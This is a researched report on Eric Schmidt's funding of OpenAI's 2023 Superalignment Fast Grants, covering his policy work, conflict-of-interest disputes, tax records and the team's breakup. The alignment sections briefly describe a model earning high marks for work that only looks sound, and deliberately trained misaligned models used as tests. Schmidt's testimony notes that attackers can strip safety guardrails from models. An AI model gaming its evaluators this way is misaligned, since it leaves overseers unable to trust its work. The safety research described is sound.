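# Eric Schmidt's Co-Funding of the OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants

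## Schmidt's AI funding and policy work before December 2023

On 14 December 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program for outside research on the alignment and safety of AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI launched the program "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google, according to its *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher who helped set up the program, wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023) that he was "very grateful to Eric Schmidt for the support".

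### Alignment and OpenAI's Superalignment team

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. The usual method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or grade a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict those grades, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. The method depends on graders who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and OpenAI expected trouble once models did work beyond human understanding. Its example was a superhuman model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Reviewers could not reliably tell whether that code was safe to run, so they could not give the grades that the training needs, and a model might earn high marks for work that only looked sound.

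OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI also used "superalignment" for the team's subject, the alignment of AI systems much smarter than humans. The company thought such systems could arrive within the decade. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over that period. The promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total could shrink as OpenAI bought or rented more chips.

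OpenAI planned to have AI do most of the alignment research. It would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale that work up to superintelligence. To provide a training signal for the first such system on tasks that people find hard to judge, OpenAI proposed having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. It also proposed studying how models generalize from tasks that people can supervise to tasks they cannot. To check the result, OpenAI would automatically search for bad behavior and for signs of problems in the model's internal workings, the study of which is called interpretability. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its methods detected them.

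OpenAI later offered the Fast Grants for work on much the same subjects. It also sought machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, in July and again in December. Schmidt's philanthropy already paid promising people to take up hard subjects, though his most visible AI work before 2023 concerned the US government and China.

### Google, the AI commission and its successor

Schmidt joined Google in 2001, ran it as chief executive until 2011 and stayed on as executive chairman and then technical adviser, according to *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (U.S. Congress, 2023), an official biography. His ties with Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended in 2020, but two years later he still owned about $5.3 billion of its stock, according to *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022), a profile in the magazine The Wire China. By then he had advised the Pentagon for several years. Around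 2016, Defense Secretary Ash Carter persuaded him to chair the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders who recommend ways for the military to adopt new technology.

From 2018 to 2021, Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the defense authorization act for 2019. The fifteen commissioners included Andy Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz, Oracle's chief executive. Their final report, published in 2021, ran to some 750 pages and mentioned China more than 600 times. The commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It called for annual federal spending of $32 billion on non-defense AI research and $8 billion at the Defense Department, and argued against a ban on autonomous weapons. Northrop reported that 54 pieces of legislation written by the commission had become law by June 2022.

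This work addressed safety, mostly as a question of values. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, noted that two of the report's sixteen chapters dealt with responsible and ethical use. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI then at Stanford, objected to the central premise. He thought the United States had an enduring lead and saw "an incentive to trump up China's AI capabilities".

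When the commission closed, Schmidt continued its work privately by founding the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in October 2021. He modeled it on a Cold War study group that Henry Kissinger had set up with Nelson Rockefeller in the 1950s. Roughly a dozen of the commission's staff, including Bajraktari, joined SCSP. The nonprofit's stated mission is to recommend ways to strengthen America's "long-term competitiveness" as AI and other technologies change its security, economy and society.

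Schmidt had little faith in regulation during these years. Asked about antitrust action against large technology companies in 2022, he told the news site Axios that "the real issue is we need to compete against China and win". In May 2023 he argued that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI and should leave that to the industry (Hetzner, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, Fortune). Funding a private grant for technical safety research, run by an AI company, is consistent with that view, but this is little evidence of his motive.

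### AI2050

Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Futures, their philanthropic venture, in 2017. In February 2022, it launched AI2050, a fellowship program for research on AI and its effects, and announced that the couple would commit $125 million to it over five years. Schmidt conceived and co-chaired the program with James Manyika, an unpaid senior adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. It grew partly out of *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of computing at MIT. The program's founders asked every fellow to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, and to consider which problems people solved to get there. At the launch, Schmidt talked about unintended consequences, saying that no one in the early days of social media had thought the platforms would disrupt elections.

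AI2050 chooses its fellows from closed nominations, so researchers cannot apply. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, the program generally reserves five awards a year for established researchers and fifteen for postdoctoral and pre-tenure researchers, but gives more when the pool is strong. Schmidt Sciences, the Schmidts' newer nonprofit, has since taken over the program. The awards at first lasted two years and now last three. Schmidt Futures (2022) set aside up to $4 million for the first fifteen early-career fellows, with a maximum of $300,000 each. The seven senior fellows of October 2023 shared up to $7 million, or about $1 million each, for two-year projects. OpenAI, by contrast, held an open call for the Fast Grants and promised to answer within four weeks of the deadline.

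A list of ten "hard problems" guides the awards. The version of June 2023, which Manyika, in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, compiled from earlier research and many conversations with experts, begins with AI that is more powerful and more useful, up to artificial general intelligence. The second problem covers the failings of existing systems, among them bias, inaccuracy and weak security. The third is the one closest to OpenAI's later program:

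- It asks for solutions to the "challenges of safety and control, human alignment and compatibility" as AI grows more capable.
- Its examples include goals that designers specify wrongly or that drift over time, systems that rewrite themselves, catastrophic risks, and "provably beneficial systems".

By the month before OpenAI formed its Superalignment team, Schmidt's own program had published a list of problems that included aligning very capable systems. On that list, "solved" can also mean staying well ahead of a problem.

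The remaining seven problems are less relevant here. They cover health, climate and basic science, the economic effects of AI, wider access to it, responsible deployment, competition between countries and companies, the adaptation of institutions, and what it means to be human when machines are so capable. The entry on competition includes the danger that developers will sacrifice safety in a race. That concern is somewhat at odds with the work of SCSP, which the Schmidts were funding to keep America ahead.

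### How much of the money concerned alignment

Schmidt Futures announced one sum for each cohort without dividing it among the ten problems, so the exact amount for alignment can't be determined. The fellows' projects give a rough idea, but the program's own labels are a poor guide, as two of the twenty 2022 fellows show. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who studies how one agent can act consistently with another's goals, is labeled "Alignment" on the Schmidt Sciences site. His project was to build systems that manage their uncertainty about what people want from them. Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, is labeled "Capabilities," but his project seeks general-purpose AI that is interpretable and provably safe. A count by label would leave it out. The project uses formal verification and programs that reason explicitly about probabilities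 as an alternative to deep learning, and Schmidt Sciences presents this approach as safer and more controllable.

Most of the other fellows worked on other subjects. The first senior fellows included Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, the Oxford legal philosopher John Tasioulas, and Daniela Rus of MIT, who was developing neural networks inspired by the brain. The seven senior projects of 2023 ranged from drug discovery in Africa to household robots and art installations, and Schmidt Futures also listed work on making AI systems more cooperative and aligned. That year's early-career class had a stronger safety element, with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. It also included Jeffrey Ding, whose public disagreement with the commission's view of China did not exclude him.

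The early-career cohort of 2022 and the senior cohort of 2023 together received at most $11 million, for 22 people in fields ranging from chemistry to philosophy. The Fast Grants provided $10 million for alignment and safety alone. OpenAI did not say how much of that came from Schmidt, but even half would have been a large increase over his alignment funding through the earlier program, where alignment was one of ten subjects.

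Schmidt's larger commitments were outside AI alignment. Schmidt Futures had a $148 million initiative to train postdoctoral researchers to use AI in physics, astronomy, biology and other sciences, which was more than all of AI2050, according to the University of Chicago's *New Schmidt Futures Fellowship at UChicago to Foster Next Generation*. In December 2021 the couple also endowed a program at Yale on AI and "national power", and Schmidt Futures ran an "AI Accelerator" for scientific uses such as climate research and chemical discovery. In 2022 Schmidt Futures counted $400 million in efforts to support talented people who apply AI and similar tools to problems in science and society. Some of this money may have helped alignment indirectly, by supporting people who later turned to it, but alignment was not its declared purpose.

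### Critics of his influence, and the replies

While giving this money, Schmidt also invested in AI companies and advised the government on AI. He held stakes in Alphabet, its spin-off SandboxAQ, the military AI contractor Rebellion Defense, Abacus.AI, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the commission had promoted spending from which its own members' companies stood to profit, and had made no specific recommendations to protect individuals from harm. EPIC's complaint about secrecy was better supported. The commission at first refused to open its meetings and records, but EPIC sued and a court ordered it to open them.

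Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in December 2022 that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest", because the commission's recommendations could direct public money to him and his business partners, who had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. Her letter relies on press reports and consists mostly of questions. She cited a report that the Air Force had selected Rebellion Defense for "up to $950 million" in contracts. That figure is a ceiling, and Northrop reported an actual Air Force award to the company of $1.5 million. Warren acknowledged that Schmidt had disclosed his stake in Beacon, a logistics firm, to the government, but objected that the public learned of it late.

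A spokesperson for Schmidt had answered the general charge earlier that year, telling Northrop that Schmidt had served three administrations and that his charitable work was "in full compliance with all applicable legal and ethical requirements". SCSP added that the commissioners generally avoided talking about individual companies and would recuse themselves where they saw a conflict. Schmidt had disclosed his own conflict of interest at a commission conference in 2019, when he introduced a Pentagon general and a Google executive and told the audience that he worked "with, and for, both of them". Northrop found no evidence that the government had favored any company he invested in. The remaining criticism is that one investor was involved in a great deal of federal AI policy, and outsiders could see little of how he used that access.

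The other dispute was over salaries. In March 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt Futures was indirectly paying two employees of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and that more than a dozen people there had past or present links to Schmidt. Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) flatly denied undue influence. According to the statement, Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors to a fund at the Federation of American Scientists, a neutral party distributed the money according to need, and Schmidt Futures had no control over appointments or policies.

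Senator Charles Grassley (2023) was unconvinced. Writing to the science office in January 2023, he cited a later Politico count of more than two dozen officials whose salaries Schmidt had helped to fund. He also cited an internal e-mail from August 2021, in which the office's deputy chief of staff for workforce wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Aidinoff spent six weeks on a federation fellowship and then became the office's acting chief of staff. If Politico quoted the e-mail correctly, officials were matching Schmidt's money to a named person, which fits poorly with a neutral pool. The e-mail does not show that Schmidt Futures picked Aidinoff or influenced his work there.

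## The December 2023 gift and Schmidt's reasons

Schmidt's money for the Fast Grants went into a program under another organization's name, as did his money for the fund at the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI mentioned him only once in its announcement, in the phrase "In partnership with Eric Schmidt". On X, formerly Twitter, the company announced the grants "together with @ericschmidt", in a post that Tom's Guide reproduced in *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*. OpenAI did not explain in either place what the partnership involved.

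### What OpenAI offered

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, a little over nine weeks after the launch, and OpenAI gave itself four weeks, until 17 March, to reply. On the program's page, OpenAI called steering AI systems much smarter than humans a "solvable machine learning problem", which helps explain why it wanted people new to alignment.

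Ten million dollars could fund five grants of the maximum size, 100 of the minimum size, or 66 student fellowships. OpenAI therefore had to choose between backing a few large labs and bringing in many new people, and it did not announce how it would divide the money. The maximum grant was about twice what a senior fellow received from AI2050. OpenAI's Agentic AI Research Grants, of $10,000 to $100,000, were separate, although Tom's Guide counted them as part of the program.

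First on OpenAI's list of research directions was weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of the Superalignment team's first paper, which OpenAI released alongside the grants. In 2023 nobody had a superhuman model to test, so the team used a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Collin Burns, a member of the team, described the experiment five days before the launch, in a talk published as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023):

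1. The team trained a small model, roughly at the level of GPT-2 from 2019, on correct answers to a language classification task. It reached a little over 60% accuracy.
2. They trained GPT-4 on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones.
3. They compared the result with a copy of GPT-4 trained on the correct answers, as a rough measure of the best it could do.

GPT-4 scored higher than the roughly 60% it would have reached by only imitating its teacher, but lower than its own best. Burns reported the same pattern across 22 language tasks. The team then changed the training so that GPT-4 could more easily disagree with its teacher when it was confident. With that change, a teacher with about 60% accuracy could train a student to over 80%.

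Burns acknowledged that the method worked less well for reward models, which grade answers in RLHF. He thought these arguably mattered more than the classification tasks. He also expected future systems to be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, so they might copy a weak supervisor's mistakes more readily than GPT-4 did. OpenAI wanted outsiders to work on problems like these.

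OpenAI also asked for work on interpretability, with an "AI lie detector" as one possible use, and on scalable oversight. A shorter list followed, which included honesty, adversarial robustness (how well a model resists inputs designed to make it fail), tests and testbeds, and chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether the reasoning a model writes out is what produces its answer).

### How the gift came about

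On the day of the launch, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen" and thanked Schmidt in the same sentence. This is the best evidence of how the program began. OpenAI's announcement also lists him first among its 18 contributors, ahead of Leike and Sutskever, who led the team. The list is not alphabetical, so the order probably reflects who did the most. Aschenbrenner therefore probably led the project inside OpenAI, and he may have brought in Schmidt's money. But "this" may mean the whole program, not specifically Schmidt's funding, and he did not write who had approached whom. He later left OpenAI and had a $1.5 billion hedge fund by October 2025, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy ...*.

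OpenAI was still changing its plans in the days before the launch. In his talk on 9 December, Burns promised $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on the team's paper over the following year. According to a note added to the transcript, OpenAI later dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants. The two sums total a little over $9 million, so OpenAI had already planned to spend most of the $10 million when it settled on a single program. The figures do not show which part was Schmidt's.

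Schmidt and OpenAI had also appeared together as funders seven weeks earlier. On 25 October 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for research on testing the most capable models. They named Schmidt as a philanthropic partner, alongside the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and two foundations. The companies' joint industry body later replaced his name with Schmidt Sciences in its list of the fund's partners, as Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* shows. An announcement like this that names Schmidt therefore doesn't reliably show which of his organizations paid.

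The name "Fast Grants" came from an earlier program for COVID-19 research. Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen started it in March 2020 after a five-minute call, according to Fortune (2023). Researchers were waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants to the pandemic, and Collison and Cowen worried that the National Institutes of Health was too slow. They offered grants of $10,000 to $500,000 and promised every decision in less than 48 hours, according to a news item on The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants* page. The donors included Schmidt Futures, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* and *In Praise of Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison* (2021) on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution.

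Schmidt had therefore helped pay for the original COVID-19 grants, but it is less certain that OpenAI modeled its program on them. OpenAI did not mention them in its announcement, and the evidence for a link is the name, the simple application and the promise of a prompt reply. OpenAI probably borrowed the name and the general idea but not the speed. Someone who applied on the first day could have waited 94 days for an answer, compared with two days in 2020. The largest grant was also four times the size of the earlier program's, so each application may have needed closer review.

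### What Schmidt said about AI risk

OpenAI did not quote Schmidt in its announcement, and Aschenbrenner thanked him without saying why Schmidt had given the money, so the program's own documents contain no first-hand account of his reasons. His general statements on AI risk are indirect evidence. The closest in time is his written testimony to the US Senate, *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security* (Schmidt).

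Schmidt submitted his testimony to the ninth AI Insight Forum, which was on national security. It was one of a series of closed-door sessions that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held with industry and outside experts. The forum took place on 6 December 2023, eight days before the launch, according to *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks Ninth AI Insight Forum* (Schumer, 2023). Schmidt probably wrote the testimony in November, since he described that month's meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi as "earlier this month". Schumer held a separate forum the same day on "Risk, Alignment & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and Axios (2023) listed Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among its participants.

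His main worry about the models themselves was proliferation. He wrote that developers tested models and added guardrails after training, and that a sophisticated attacker could apparently remove these guardrails easily. Smaller models, many of them open source, were only eighteen months to two years behind the leading ones, so a discovery at one company would spread around the world within a few years. He expected models to become 1,000 to 10,000 times more powerful over the next decade, and called the coming systems "polymathic, learning, imprecise, and unpredictable".

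He proposed setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reached one, "then we should stop and consider how to handle this new capability". He expected developers to publish most of their alignment training sets so that others could find errors, but thought some dangers were serious enough that the tests for them should be secret. He did not specify who would set the thresholds or enforce the stop. In May he had wanted to leave regulation to the industry, and he did not clearly withdraw that view in his testimony.

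Much of the rest concerned war and competition with China. Schmidt repeated the commission's call for more federal spending on AI research and warned that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade if they did not adopt AI faster. He thought governments were unlikely to agree on weapons restrictions but could probably agree on "meaningful human control". He had also spoken about AI and national security at Harvard in October and discussed the potential risks of AI development, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former CEO and Chairman of Google Eric Schmidt Talks AI* (2023).

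These concerns only partly fit the Fast Grants. Schmidt mainly feared people who would misuse a powerful model, while the Superalignment team feared a model that its own developers could not supervise. Solving the team's problem would not stop an attacker who obtains a copy of a well-aligned model and trains the alignment out of it. Schmidt's testimony is closer to the lower items on OpenAI's list, adversarial robustness and testing, and closer still to the AI Safety Fund. He mentioned neither the grants nor superintelligence. The testimony shows that he thought the safety methods of 2023 were weak, which is a good reason to fund better ones, but it is not evidence that he shared OpenAI's belief that superintelligence could arrive within ten years.

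### His stake in Anthropic

Schmidt invested in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, in 2021. Anthropic named him among the investors in its $124 million Series A, an early funding round led by Tallinn. The company said it would focus in the near term on research to make large models more reliable and easier to interpret, and to build human feedback more tightly into their development. *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, recounts that Schmidt met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, years before the company existed and visited him at home in 2018.

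The size of the stake became public only in October 2026, in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Eric Schmidt's Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Schmidt had invested tens of millions of dollars and owned about 1% of the company. Schmidt and Anthropic declined to comment, and it was unclear whether he had sold any shares. Anthropic was worth $461 million in 2021, so 1% would have cost less than $5 million then. If the reported investment is right, his percentage must have been larger at first and then shrunk through sales or later funding rounds.

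At the $2 trillion valuation that investors were discussing that October, a 1% stake would have been worth $20 billion. Anthropic went public the next month at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), which makes the stake worth about $15 billion at the offering price. Schmidt was already an investor when he funded the Fast Grants in December 2023, but he had less at risk than these sums because Anthropic was worth far less then.

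His Senate testimony was not very open about this. He listed Anthropic's Claude 2 among the leading models without mentioning that he had invested in the company. He did describe himself as an investor in "many other companies", but at the end of a list of smaller models, after Meta's and Mistral's. The investment was already public, since Anthropic had published his name two years earlier.

Such a stake arguably compromises a safety donor. Schmidt gains when AI companies grow, and could lose a great deal if research on AI's dangers led governments to restrict them. Technical alignment research suits such an investor because success makes AI products more dependable and easier to sell. The Fast Grants paid for technical research, not for work on whether to slow AI down or how to regulate it. Anthropic could also use the results, because OpenAI was asking for interpretability research and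 better ways to supervise models, both close to what Anthropic had promised its investors. Warren's objection had concerned public money, but a private donor also has some influence over which safety questions researchers work on.

However, an investor who cared only about Anthropic had little reason to pay for a program with OpenAI's name on it. The grants brought OpenAI credit and introduced it to promising researchers, and the first research direction OpenAI listed built on its own paper. Academics also normally publish their findings, so Google or a Chinese laboratory could use them as freely as Anthropic could. The benefit to Anthropic was unlikely to be large. Even if Schmidt had paid the entire $10 million, that would be less than 0.1% of his stake's value at the offering price. But a gift that small relative to his holdings would also be a cheap way to improve an investor's reputation.

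Schmidt may have seen both the gift and his investment in Anthropic as ways to pay for safer AI. Anthropic presented itself in 2021 mainly as a safety research company, and Tallinn, who led its Series A, also supported the AI Safety Fund. But Schmidt has invested in Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs too, and an early investor hopes for a return in any case.

On balance, the charge that Schmidt used the Fast Grants to favor Anthropic is weak. The broader charge, that he favored research that would not threaten the industry, is harder to dismiss because he had money in many AI companies and would gain from greater public trust in AI whichever company's name was on the program. To support it, a critic would need evidence from the grants that Schmidt had a say in choosing them, or that the program turned away good work because it was unwelcome to AI companies.

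## Where the money went and who decided

The best evidence on Schmidt's share of the funding and his influence over the grants comes from the tax returns of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which was renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. These returns, filed each year on Form 990, are public and show the gifts the nonprofit received and the grants it paid. They account for about half of the $10 million but do not name donors.

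### Schmidt's share

Yadav posted the call for applications on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. A commenter wrote that "at least half the funding comes from Schmidt futures (not OpenAI)", which would be at least $5 million, and that OpenAI was publicizing and administering the program. The commenter gave no source, so the claim may have been based on inside knowledge or rumor.

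The nonprofit's accounts fit the comment well. Contributions rose from $1,611 in 2022 to $5,023,159 in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, then fell to $4,433 in 2024, according to the following year's return. OpenAI reported no gifts to the nonprofit from its own companies in 2023, so the money came from outside. In 2024 the nonprofit paid $4,927,000 in awards labeled "Superalignment Research Grant", within 2% of what it had received the year before. The simplest explanation is that Schmidt gave about $5 million to the nonprofit, which passed it on to researchers, and that OpenAI paid for the rest of the program without going through the nonprofit.

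This is still an inference. A public charity may withhold its donors' names from the public copy of its return, and OpenAI's schedule of contributors for 2023 shows the word "RESTRICTED" in place of both the name and the amount. Another donor could have given the money, at any time that year and for any purpose. The nonprofit also didn't need a new gift to pay for the grants, because it began 2023 with net assets of $18.6 million.

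Two other entries fit the explanation less well. OpenAI reported no assets with donor restrictions at the end of 2023. If Schmidt had given money specifically for alignment grants and OpenAI had not yet awarded any, the gift would normally be counted among those assets.

The other entry is in the calculation that a charity uses to show that it has broad public support:

1. The charity adds up its contributions over five years.
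2. It subtracts the part of each large donor's giving that exceeds 2% of its total support for the period. Gifts from government bodies and from other publicly supported charities are exempt from this step.
3. It divides what remains by its total support.

For the 2023 return, 2% was about $836,000. If Schmidt himself or a private foundation gave the $5 million, OpenAI should have subtracted about $4.2 million. It subtracted nothing, in that return or the next. If that is correct, the money probably came from another public charity. It could still have been Schmidt's, since wealthy donors often give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends gifts. OpenAI may also have made a mistake. In the same schedule of the 2023 return, it labeled the five columns one year too early.

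The payment might also appear in the accounts of the Schmidts' foundations. One of them, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, has had the heads of both SCSP and Schmidt Sciences on its payroll. ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* lists charitable disbursements of $254.7 million in 2023, so $5 million would have been about 2% of the fund's giving that year. ProPublica's summary gives only totals, but a private foundation must list every grant in its full return. An entry for OpenAI there, or in the return of the couple's other foundation, the Schmidt Family Foundation, would confirm the gift, but Schmidt could also have paid personally or through a donor-advised fund, so the lack of an entry would not rule it out.

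Schmidt probably gave about $5 million, and probably through the nonprofit. The amount is more certain than the route because the forum comment and the accounts both support that figure, though neither proves it.

### The grants

The nonprofit paid $2,641,712 in grants in 2023. None were labeled as Superalignment grants, which is unsurprising because the program opened in mid-December. Much of the money went to experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. The largest grant was $395,000 to New York University for ethics and journalism.

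In 2024 the nonprofit's grants rose to $7,610,333. Almost two-thirds of that went to 14 Superalignment awards at 13 institutions:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two awards, $170,000 and $102,000) | $272,000 |
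| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,927,000** |

Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received 39% of the money, but neither got half of the $2 million maximum. Nine of the 14 awards were for $250,000 or less. OpenAI therefore used this part of the budget mostly to back modest projects at many institutions instead of a few large laboratories. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops and studies open-source language models, was the only recipient that was not a university or academic institute.

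The remaining $2.7 million went to other causes, some related to alignment. The nonprofit gave $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, the same amount as in 2023. It also paid $1 million to Meridian Prime for an "AI Safety Fund". The payment was probably OpenAI's contribution to the industry fund of that name, which Schmidt also supported.

About $5.1 million of the promised $10 million is not in these returns. Some of it probably went to students. OpenAI told applicants that it generally hoped to pay the computing half of each fellowship directly to the student, so that the student, not the university, would control it. But the nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals or foreign organizations in 2024. Any larger payments to either must have come from another source, such as one of OpenAI's companies or Schmidt himself, or been made in another year. Cornell and Pennsylvania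 each received exactly $150,000, the full value of a fellowship, so these may have been fellowships paid through the universities. The nonprofit may also have paid later instalments of its grants in 2025. The program therefore paid out at least $4.9 million, and the final total could be much higher.

OpenAI described the purpose of every award in the same three words and did not name the researchers or their projects. The tax return shows which institutions got the money, but not what the researchers studied, such as weak-to-strong generalization or interpretability, or what they found. To learn that, readers have to find the researchers' papers that acknowledge the grants.

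### Selection and reporting

OpenAI ran the program, and its staff probably chose the grantees. The guidance did not name the people who would read the applications or mention an outside panel or Schmidt. OpenAI asked applicants to "crisply describe" their background, what they would work on and why it mattered for the alignment of artificial general intelligence. It also asked them to keep the main application short because it expected a large number of applications.

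The conditions for grantees were light. OpenAI asked for a brief progress email every quarter and expected grantees to publish or otherwise make public their results when the grant ended. It planned to invite them to a Slack workspace with its own researchers and others in the field, and to arrange office hours where they could discuss their work. In the 2024 tax return, OpenAI said of the nonprofit's grants in general that it "may require" a written agreement and periodic reports, depending on the grant.

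The short reports suited a program meant to be fast, but the duty to publish mattered more because without it, OpenAI could have used the grants as cheap contract research and kept the findings to itself. But the quarterly emails went only to OpenAI, so outsiders could not follow projects in progress or see whether any had failed.

Schmidt's formal powers depend on how he paid. Charities must disclose on Form 990 whether they keep donor-advised funds or similar accounts whose donors have a right to advise on how the money is distributed. OpenAI answered no for 2023 and 2024. If Schmidt gave his money to the nonprofit, he therefore had no right to advise on which researchers received it. He could still have suggested names informally, and OpenAI's staff could have asked for his opinion. If he paid one of OpenAI's companies or the grantees directly, OpenAI's answer is irrelevant to his role.

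This is mildly reassuring, given Schmidt's investments in AI companies. But OpenAI also had an interest in the choice, since it was deciding which outside scientists to pay for work on the dangers of systems like its own. Researchers who wanted another grant had a reason to stay on good terms with it. A second funder could have reduced this problem by appointing independent reviewers. Schmidt's foundation later selected grantees for its own programs, but there is no public sign that he asked for a separate selection here.

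### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI had promised to answer applicants by 17 March 2024. Within about two months, the people most closely associated with the program had left. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had helped set it up, left in April. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, announced their departures within days of each other in mid-May. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work, according to Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

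Sutskever may have stopped taking part much earlier. In November 2023, as a member of the nonprofit's board, he voted to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom the company rehired within days. People familiar with the team told Kahn that Sutskever had no role in directing it after Thanksgiving, three weeks before the Fast Grants launched. OpenAI still listed him as a contributor to the announcement.

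The departures also exposed a dispute over the computing power that OpenAI had promised the team in July 2023. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by that month. They said the team got much less in the company's regular quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. The shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

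All of these sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, writing on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The sources disagreed mainly about timing. Five told Kahn that the problem grew worse after the board crisis in November, while another said the team had faced it from the beginning.

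Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise meant. It covered four years, and one source said nobody ever told the team how the company would calculate the 20%. OpenAI could have meant an equal amount each year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year, in which case it was not yet behind in May 2024. This defense is weak because OpenAI closed the team with more than three years left, so the team could never receive the rest. It also doesn't explain why executives kept turning down requests from a team so far below its promised share.

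The grants were less exposed to these decisions. A university with OpenAI's money in its account could continue its project whatever happened inside the company, and the student fellowships included money for computing. OpenAI's own alignment researchers had to compete for chips with teams building products. If OpenAI kept to its timetable and a grant lasted a year, about ten months of the work came after the team had gone. The nonprofit paid its awards in 2024, but the tax return does not give the dates, so some of the money may have arrived after May.

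The grantees lost much of what OpenAI had offered them besides money. The office hours and online workspace depended on alignment researchers having time to spare, and OpenAI was now assigning those researchers to other work. The company had also hoped to extend the fellowships beyond their first year "if this goes well", but by May its priorities were changing. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike with a plan that, in Kahn's summary, emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. Much of the work OpenAI had requested in December was about future models.

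### What the outside money added

Even if Schmidt gave half of the $10 million, the program would not necessarily have been half the size without him. OpenAI's nonprofit ended 2023 with $21.1 million in net assets, enough to pay for every grant itself. The company has not explained what it would have done without his gift. It had planned to spend almost as much before it settled on a single program, though it may already have been counting on Schmidt's money.

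The program was useful to researchers as a new source of funds, regardless of who paid. Another commenter under Yadav's post urged effective altruist organizations and independent researchers to apply, arguing that the movement would increasingly need money from outside its own donors. Schmidt's name may have helped by making the program look like more than a company's recruitment drive. But he seems to have had no public duties in it, so his name alone did not guarantee its independence.

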